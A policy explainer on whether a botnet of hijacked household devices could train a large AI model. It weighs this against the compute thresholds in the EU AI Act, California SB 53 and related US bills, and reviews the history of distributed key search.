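# Hijacked IoT devices and AI training-compute thresholds

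## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Companies have mostly done this in data centres, where very fast networks connect thousands of specialised chips, and governments have written rules on AI training with such places in mind. A botnet is a large group of internet-connected devices that someone controls without their owners' consent. Some botnets consist largely of household devices such as cameras, routers and TV boxes. The claim is that whoever controls such a botnet could train a large AI model on it and so evade the rules.

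The idea comes from an analogy with codebreaking. A botnet can in principle search for a secret key by trying every possible value, because each device can test its own share of the values without communicating with the others. Training a model also consists of many small calculations, so the argument is that hijacked devices could divide up a training run in the same way.

### Two meanings of "evade"

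The first question is coverage: a rule's wording might not include a training run on a botnet, in which case the rule places no duty on anyone. The second is detection: the rule might apply in full, but nobody might ever find out that the run took place. People who make the claim often conflate the two questions, and the evidence for each is quite different.

Whether a rule covers training on hijacked devices depends on what it counts. An operation threshold applies once the total arithmetic used to train a model passes a set figure, wherever the machines are. A cluster threshold applies to machines that are in one place, share a fast network and exceed a set computing speed. Hijacked cameras in a hundred thousand homes are not such a cluster, so of the two, only an operation threshold could cover them. An assessor can find out which kind a rule uses by reading the legal text.

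Whether a training run can be detected depends on what traces it would leave and who could see them. Much of the worry in the policy literature is about detection. The newsletter Import AI (2024) observed that many things in AI policy rely on the idea that "centralized blobs of compute" will define the frontier. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that computing is easy to track while it sits in a few large sites, and that many proposals for monitoring AI assume training over the internet will stay far behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the physical detectability of the largest training runs the foundational premise of the whole approach, and says it could erode within a decade if training across many sites keeps scaling.

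None of these papers is about hijacked cameras. Research on hidden training usually assumes someone with legitimate access to powerful hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), for instance, considers a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and an operator who runs a data centre. So an assessor cannot assume that the general worry about hidden training applies to botnets.

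The remedies differ too. Legislators can close a gap in coverage by changing a definition, but that does nothing about a training run that nobody sees, especially when the person behind it is already breaking the law by hijacking the machines. A rule can cover cases its drafters never imagined. The most likely mistake at this stage is to conclude that a rule can be evaded because its drafters never thought of household devices.

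### Counting operations

The usual unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.2 × 1.5. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine works. Multiplying a machine's FLOP/s by its running time gives the total FLOP it performs, just as multiplying a car's speed by its driving time gives the distance it travels.

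Epoch AI gives a worked example. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak speed of 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. A pool that kept up that speed for a hundred days would therefore perform

2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> s ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which is about the scale of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. A slower pool could reach the same total by running for longer, at least on paper. This is why a figure in FLOP/s alone can never show that a run crosses an operation threshold.

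Writers use "FLOPS" for both the speed of a computation and the total number of operations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what such training means for AI governance, uses it for the speed of Folding@home and, about a page later, for the total on which regulators base their thresholds. The context makes the meaning clear there, but it may not in a news story about botnets, so an assessor should first check whether a figure is per second or a total.

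### Devices, botnets and keys

An Internet of Things (IoT) device is an everyday object, such as a camera, with a small computer and an internet connection. *Towards Developing Network forensic mechanism for Botnet Activities in the IoT* (2017) includes "low processing power" in its definition of these devices. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a botnet as a network of compromised systems that can be instructed to perform coordinated tasks. The number of devices in a botnet does not measure its computing power, because IoT devices are weak while some botnets consist of powerful servers. Evidence about server botnets is of little use for judging what hijacked cameras can do.

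Botnets vary widely in size. Aisuru, which consists of routers, security cameras and similar devices, had spread to at least 700,000 of them by October 2025, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). JDY, which Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* links to Chinese state-backed hackers, has just over 1,500.

A key is the secret number that unlocks encrypted data, and key search means finding it by trying every possible value. This work is easy to divide. A three-digit bicycle lock, for example, has a thousand combinations, so ten people with identical copies of the lock can try a hundred each. They only need to communicate at the start, to agree on who tries what, and at the end, when one of them finds the combination. Computer scientists call work that splits up this way embarrassingly parallel. The example doesn't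 show how much dividing the search helps against a real key, which has vastly more possible values.

### One step of training

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training starts with numbers that give useless answers and improves them a little at a time. In each step of training a language model, as Kryś and colleagues describe it, the model makes predictions for a stretch of known text. The training program compares the predictions with the actual text, then adjusts the model's numbers to make its next predictions slightly better.

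As a simple example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single number, *w*. Say *w* is currently 2, and the right answer for the input 3 is 12.

1. Predict: 2 × 3 = 6.
2. Measure the error. A common choice is the squared difference, (6 − 12)² = 36.
3. Compute the gradient. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to *w*: 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36. The minus sign means that raising *w* will lower the error.
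4. Update: move *w* a small fraction of that amount, say one hundredth, in the direction that helps. It becomes 2.36.
5. Repeat. The prediction is now 7.08 and the squared error about 24.

A real model's gradient has one entry for every number in the model. Each entry is a slope, which the program scales and reverses to get a small correction to that number. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion numbers, was updated this way roughly 235,000 times.

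The fifth line of the example shows how training differs from key search. The second step starts from 2.36, a value produced by the first step. A person with a bicycle lock can try combination 700 without knowing whether combination 300 worked, but step 700 of a training run can't begin until the earlier steps have finished. Many machines can share the work within a step by each processing different text, but they must then combine their corrections so that their copies of the model match again. This exchange is called synchronisation, and much of what follows depends on how long it takes.

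### Why the analogy is tempting

Both jobs require a huge number of operations, and both look like a matter of simply performing enough of them. Millions of routers and TV boxes are nearly idle for much of the day. Folding@home shows that many ordinary machines can together supply a very large amount of computing power.

The worry is also older than the current rules. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed a way for volunteers to train a large model together on their own computers. It also noted that an attacker could use a hacked machine for training without its owner noticing, much as botnets already mine cryptocurrency. In 2020 this was a remark about a proposal, but by the end of 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect had trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on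 chips spread across continents.

The analogy is suspect for two reasons. The operation counts measure different things, since testing a key mostly involves whole numbers and rearranging bits, while FLOP counts cover arithmetic on decimals. More important, an operation count measures the amount of work but not how it can be divided among machines. The Folding@home record also needs careful reading. At its peak, the project used about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics chips supplied around 94% of the speed. The ordinary processors supplied the rest, and most of them were surely faster than anything inside a camera. Kryś and colleagues also warn against treating even the total speed as a measure of capacity for AI training, which is a very different workload.

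### Where a botnet fits

Policy writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. Kryś and colleagues distinguish them by how many parties contribute computing power and how many sites it is spread across.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised (no known example) | Decentralised (Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1) |

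They define distributed training as training across physically distant pools of computing with a central entity in charge, and decentralised training as training that uses computing a community provides, with no central coordinator. They add that no project has yet become fully decentralised.

A botnet clearly belongs in the right-hand column, but its row is harder to decide. The run is distributed in that one party controls what the machines do. It also looks decentralised, because the machines and electricity belong to hundreds of thousands of people, except that they never agreed to take part. Both terms carry assumptions that fail here. "Distributed" suggests a company with a name, an address and its own data centres, while "decentralised" suggests willing contributors who install the right software, perhaps buy a better graphics card, and leave the machine on overnight. The owner of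 a hijacked camera does none of this and may unplug it at any moment.

Kryś and colleagues' main concern about a truly decentralised training run is that it might have no obvious point at which anyone could intervene. A centrally controlled botnet has such a point, even if it is well hidden. JDY was once part of a larger network, whose main section became largely defunct after researchers exposed it and the US government moved against it in late 2023 and early 2024. JDY itself was down to about 650 devices in January 2024. Black Lotus Labs report that it has more than doubled in size since, so a botnet may survive a takedown. But a training run that lost most of its machines halfway through would be in serious trouble, even if the botnet later recovered.

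### The public record

As of early December 2026, no known public report describes a botnet that trained a large AI model, whether on household devices or any others. Several reports describe cases similar enough that a careless summary could misreport them as examples.

The closest is an advertisement on an underground forum, which Morag (2026) describes in *Mycelium Framework*. It offers a botnet as a platform for AI work, the first such offer that Flare, Morag's security firm, had recorded. The seller lists inference, which means running existing models, and password cracking, which is closely related to key search, but not training. The seller supplied no source code and no proof that the system runs. Morag says the post may be fake, though he considers everything in it technically feasible.

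In November 2025 an intruder took over a customer's Amazon cloud account and, according to the security company Sysdig, rented machines with data-centre graphics chips at the customer's expense to train models. The case suggests that a thief who wants to train a model seeks hardware suited to training.

Hijackers who control hardware suitable for AI training may use it for something else. Kenney (2026), in *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers*, reports on a botnet that targeted thousands of AI servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

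The documented link between IoT botnets themselves and AI is data collection. Aisuru's operators rent out their devices as relays, and Krebs on Security reports that companies collecting material for AI projects send their traffic through such relays so that it seems to come from ordinary homes. This uses the devices' internet connections but very little of their processing power. Another botnet, JDY, scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Academic papers that mention both botnets and machine learning are usually about using machine learning to detect botnets. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023) describes a detector that the IoT devices train jointly, each on its own data. It is therefore defensible to say that IoT devices can train a model, provided the model is small.

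The absence of any report is decent evidence that nobody has trained an AI model on hijacked devices at scale, but much weaker evidence that nobody could. Botnets are secret by design, so a small experiment on a few hundred devices could easily have gone unrecorded. But security companies follow the big botnets for years and publish what they are used for, and it would be odd for all of them to miss hundreds of thousands of devices working on a single job for months.

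### The order of the questions

A claim of this kind can fail at several points, and it saves effort to begin with those that are cheapest to check.

1. What does the rule count? If it counts total operations wherever the machines stand, a botnet has no special exemption and only detection is left to argue about.
2. Does the comparison with key search hold? A botnet's success at one job supports a claim about another only if both jobs divide in the same way.
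3. How much computing does the pool hold? The number of devices, times the speed of each, times the length of the run gives an upper limit. If even that limit falls short of an operation threshold, the run has evaded nothing. It is simply too small for the rule.
4. Could these devices do this work? Each would have to store its part of the job and exchange results over a home connection.
5. What have others managed? Projects with willing participants and far better machines show what training over the internet has achieved under kinder conditions.
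6. Who would notice? This comes last because the answer depends on how large the run would have to be, how long it would take and how much the devices would have to send.

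## Which rules count operations and which count machines in one place

As of December 2026, the compute thresholds in force in the European Union and California count the operations used to train a model, regardless of where the machines are. Several US documents also contain thresholds for machines in one place, but none of them is in force.

| Rule | Operation threshold | Cluster threshold | Status in December 2026 |
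|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | Bill in Congress, since revised |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, in one data centre, network over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 |
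| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, data-centre network over 300 Gbit/s | Never finalised |
| California SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus a cost test | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, data-centre network over 100 Gbit/s | Vetoed September 2024 |

### How the European Union counts

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and places the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that risk once the total computation used to train a model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission may decide that a model below the threshold does.

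The duties include testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. They fall on the "provider", meaning anyone, in any country, who develops the model and places it on the EU market, whether for money or free of charge. The Act therefore regulates the supply of models more than their training. Someone who trained a large model on hijacked devices and then released it in the EU would be a provider. If they kept the model to themselves, most of the duties would probably not apply, but the same is true of a model trained in a data centre.

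These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power a year later to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. They are not binding law, but they show how the regulator reads the Act. Under the guidelines, a model probably counts if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This lower threshold is only indicative, because a model above it may still be too narrow, such as one that only transcribes speech.

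The guidelines also describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × average share of that peak achieved

Suppose a company runs 2,000 chips for 50 days (4.32 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds). Each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and averages 40% of that. The total is 2,000 × 4.32 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

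The architecture-based approach starts from the model. For the most common type of language model it comes down to

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that make up the model and the tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The six has a simple origin. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again.

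This formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well under the EU line. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well over it. An assessor who takes a model's size from a headline can easily overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten or more.

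The guidelines let a provider use any method whose result it judges accurate to within 30%. Neither formula has a term for where the machines are or who owns them. The hardware-based formula counts a hundred thousand weak devices in the same way as a hundred fast chips. The two methods could give different results for an unreliable pool of devices, because the hardware-based one includes work that devices repeat after others drop out, while the other counts only the training that the finished model needed.

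### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. Foundation models are roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

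The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so training done in integer arithmetic still counts. But it counts only operations used to train a foundation model. A botnet that performed 10<sup>26</sup> integer operations while searching for a key would therefore not break this law, though it would break others.

A "frontier developer" is any person who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. The definition covers individuals as well as companies, and it applies from the start of a run that is meant to be large enough. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if their own computing is enough. In the botnet case, the frontier developer would be the hijacker, not the camera owners, who have neither trained a model nor started to.

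The California Legislature expected the threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) to become outdated. One of the act's findings acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. One criterion for the review is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. An operation threshold does badly on this criterion because usually only whoever ran the training knows the total number of operations.

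The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Many summaries still describe that version, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, including a tier for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that both laws place duties only on those who develop models. The owner of a data centre has no duties under either law unless it is also the developer.

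Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with Illinois adding an independent third-party audit of safety practices. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, also groups the three together as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their numbers may still differ, so an assessor should take the Illinois threshold from the signed text.

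California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals do not change who is covered today.

### The FRONTIER Act

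No federal equivalent exists yet. The bill with the clearest published threshold is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls it potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from California. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, again including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The published draft prints the figure as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has the correct exponent. The error is harmless here, but people often drop exponents when they copy legal texts, and "1026 operations" in a news story almost certainly means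 10<sup>26</sup>.

The bill defines a frontier developer as an "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, such a model. Its definitions don't specify whether an entity can be a single person, so a lone hijacker might argue that the bill doesn't cover them, an argument that wouldn't be available under SB 53. A court would probably reject it.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold by regulation but not lower it. That fits the expectation that ordinary models will use more and more computing, but it fits less well with the possibility that better methods will let people train dangerous models with less, which would help anyone training on a weak pool of machines.

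*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the bill in November, with a federal minimum for AI legislation. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals in Congress as of 4 December: the revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. These texts are changing within weeks, so a claim about "the federal threshold" needs a date and the name of a bill.

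### Rules about clusters

The idea that compute rules are about data centres comes largely from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required reports to the government about "large-scale computing clusters". Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster was a set of machines that met three conditions:

1. They were physically together in a single data centre.
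2. A data-centre network of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through one another.
3. Together they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10<sup>20</sup> integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The third condition corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of its peak, it would need about a month. The cluster threshold therefore covered sites that could quickly train a model large enough to cross the operation threshold.

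Companies, individuals and other organisations had to report any cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, even if the machines had never trained anything. A cluster threshold appeals to regulators because a building full of chips exists before the training run begins, and people other than the developer know about it.

But the order also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA. These thresholds had no condition about location. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

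In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular. It kept both kinds of threshold, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, but raised the network figure from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The department never finalised it. S. 5616, which Senator Mitt Romney introduced in December 2024 as the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, also included a definition of this type. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when the 118th Congress ended.

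California had tried a similar combination in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have placed duties on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers, according to CSIS. Its definition of a cluster required data-centre networking of more than 100 Gbit/s, but did not require the machines to be in a single building.

### Both kinds applied to a botnet

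A botnet of household devices fails all three conditions of the executive order's cluster definition. The devices are in different homes. They connect over home internet rather than a data-centre network, and a 100 Mbit/s home connection has a thousandth of the required network speed. Even Folding@home at its peak had only about a fortieth of the required computing speed.

Dropping the single-building condition, as SB 1047 did, would not bring hijacked devices within these texts' definition of a "cluster", because the network condition alone excludes them. A larger botnet would not qualify either, because adding cameras raises the total speed but still leaves the devices on home connections rather than a data-centre network.

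The botnet's operator could still be covered by the rules. An operation threshold applies to the total arithmetic done on all the devices, so splitting the work into a million small pieces doesn't change the count. If the total for a foundation model passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model is a frontier model under SB 53, and the hijacker is a frontier developer. If the total passes 10<sup>25</sup> and the hijacker releases the model in the EU, the presumption of systemic risk applies.

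A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP falls below all of these frontier thresholds, whether it was trained on hijacked cameras or rented H100s.

### Revenue and spending tests

A botnet operator could be covered by a rule and still have few duties under it, because most of the American texts place their main duties on large companies, and the operator is unlikely to look like one on paper.

| Rule | Size test for the main duties | What a smaller developer above the compute line must do |
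|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | All the duties for systemic-risk models |
| California SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Publish a basic report when releasing a model, and report critical safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months | Much the same as in California, but also obey emergency orders |

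SB 53 reserves its most demanding obligations for large frontier developers, as the National Law Review explains. They must write, publish and follow a detailed safety framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers who reach only the compute threshold have to produce just a high-level transparency report. That report is due only when the developer makes the model available to someone else. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A hijacker would therefore be covered by SB 53 but have very few obligations under it.

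These tests include the revenue of affiliates. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. At least in principle, a hijacker working secretly for a very large company would therefore count as large.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts "amounts paid or incurred" for AI development. A hijacker pays for neither the devices nor the electricity, so the total would stay small however much computing the botnet supplied. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* instead set limits of $100 million for full training runs and $10 million for fine-tuned models, both calculated at the average market price of renting the computing from a cloud company. The calculated cost is therefore the same whether the developer rents, owns or steals the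 machines.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. This would have exceeded SB 1047's cost threshold, but it is only about a seventh of the spending needed to qualify as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would therefore also miss an honest start-up that trained a single very large model and did little else.

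The FRONTIER Act makes up for this in one respect. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its internal use, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. However, the Secretary could only send an order to someone whose identity is known.

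### The dispute over a 10<sup>25</sup> line

A lower operation threshold is easier for any pool of machines to reach. At Folding@home's peak speed, a pool would in theory take 476 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but only 48 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup>. American politicians and companies spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about whether to adopt the lower figure, so their debate matters for the botnet question.

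The figure comes from a policy framework that the AI company Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on what models can do might make sense.

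A confidential draft of an Anthropic bill became public in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the news site Politico obtained it and that a company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the bill's compute threshold. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he asked whether 10<sup>25</sup> is still the frontier. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

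Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal legislation in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles, beginning with risk assessments and ending with control over the pace of frontier AI. David Sacks addressed the subject again on 30 November, replying that the proposed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP cutoff would burden small developers and favour well-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff.

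Amodei had answered a similar charge from Sacks in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He added that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending.

Sacks is right that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP no longer marks the frontier, since GPT-4 used about twice that much in 2023. But under the June framework, a start-up that crossed the compute threshold would have no duties until it also became a very large business. His objection is stronger as a prediction. If nearly every serious developer eventually trains above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, only the revenue and spending tests will determine which of them have duties, and the main disagreement will be whether those tests are set high enough.

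Safety advocates objected to a different part of the draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

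The June framework's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but it would cover fewer botnet hijackers because a developer who fails its size test has no duties. Under SB 53, the same person would still count as a frontier developer. If Congress lowers the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, whether botnets are more tightly regulated will therefore depend on the other conditions that come with it.

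### Where assessors go wrong

Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, had one threshold for computing clusters and a separate threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with no condition about location. The California law that is in force has only a threshold on total operations. The most common mistake with these texts is to treat every compute threshold as a rule about data centres. Someone who reads only the order's widely quoted cluster definition will correctly find that a botnet is not a cluster, but may wrongly conclude that training on one escapes American compute rules. The quickest way to tell the thresholds apart is by their units, since only the cluster thresholds are set in operations per second.

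## How key search scales across many weak machines

The idea of training a model on a botnet relies on a comparison with codebreaking. Codebreaking does work across many weak machines, and large pools of ordinary computers have found secret keys several times since 1995.

### Handing out the keys

A *k*-bit key is a string of *k* zeros and ones, so it has 2<sup>k</sup> possible values. Each machine tests its own range of values independently. A coordinating computer hands out the ranges and tracks which ones are still untested. If a machine finds the key, it reports it. Otherwise, it reports "not found" and receives another range.

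DESCHALL, a volunteer project, worked this way in 1997 when it broke a message encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard at the time. A 56-bit DES key has about 72 quadrillion (7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) possible values. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998), written by two of the project's leaders, describes how they ran it.

DESCHALL's software adjusted the key ranges so that each took a machine about half an hour. For most of the project the coordinator was a slow office computer on a 28.8 kilobit-per-second line, and it easily handled about 10,000 machines. An equal share of that line is less than three bits per second per machine, or about 650 bytes for every half hour of work. The main difficulty was verifying reports of "not found", so the software sent back extra data from the calculation to prove that it had done the work.

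### The expected time

If every value is equally likely to be the key, a search finds it on average after trying half of them. For *N* machines that each test *r* keys per second,

expected time = 2<sup>k−1</sup> / (*N* × *r*)

and the worst case is twice as long. On DESCHALL's busiest day about 14,000 machines took part and the project tested about 7 billion keys per second, or 500,000 per machine. At that rate the expected time for a DES key is

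2<sup>55</sup> / (14,000 × 500,000) ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

which is about 60 days.

If the machines run at different speeds, the total speed is the sum of their speeds rather than *N* × *r*. A slow machine tests fewer keys but doesn't hold up the others, and it can still find the right key. The computer that found the DESCHALL key had a 90 MHz processor and tested about 250,000 keys per second, about 1/28,000 of the project's peak speed.

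When a machine drops out, only the range it was working on is left unfinished, and the coordinator can give that range to another machine. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, describes an extreme case from August 1995, when about 200 people searched for a 40-bit key. They found it in 31.8 hours, after testing 47% of the values. The coordinator had assigned another 22%, nearly a third of all the values it handed out, but never received the results. The other machines kept searching, but if the key had been in a missing range, the group would have had to assign that range again.

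### The record since 1997

In January 1997, RSA Data Security published thirteen encrypted messages and offered prizes for the keys, to show how weak short keys were. One message used DES and the other twelve used RC5, a cipher that allows keys of different lengths. The company held more DES contests in 1998 and 1999.

| Search | Key | Time | Share of keys tested | Peak keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
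| DESCHALL, 1997 | 56-bit DES | 96 to 141 days, depending on the starting date | 25% | 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| distributed.net, 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | 250 days | 47% | 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| distributed.net, early 1998 | 56-bit DES | 40 days | 88% | 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| EFF machine, July 1998 | 56-bit DES | 56 hours | 25% | 8.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> (average) |
| distributed.net and EFF machine, 1999 | 56-bit DES | 22 hours 15 minutes | 22% | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
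| distributed.net, 1997–2002 | 64-bit RC5 | 1,757 days | 85% | 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| distributed.net, since December 2002 | 72-bit RC5 | Still running | 15.7% by March 2026 | 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> (average, early 2026) |

The first DES search took longer than the usual figure of 96 days, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 1999), a digital-rights group, repeats in a press release. The contest opened on 28 January 1997, and the team announced its success on 18 June, 141 days later. According to the project's data sheet, which Gering (1997) circulated in *DESCHALL Press Release*, the project launched on 18 February and the team found the key on 17 June, 119 days later. The 96 days probably cover only the main phase of the search, because counting back from the discovery gives 13 March, the day after the team built the version of the program that found the key.

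Accounts also differ on the share of keys tested. Clayton gives 51.8%, but the team, which had the server's records, counted 17.7 quadrillion keys, or 24.6%.

These shares matter because luck affects how long any one search takes. In early 1998, distributed.net, a larger volunteer network, tested keys more than eight times as fast as DESCHALL, yet needed about 40 days because it had to test 88% of the possible keys, while DESCHALL had stopped at a quarter. *The secret message is* (McNett, 1998) reports 39 days, but the start and end times it lists are slightly over 40 days apart.

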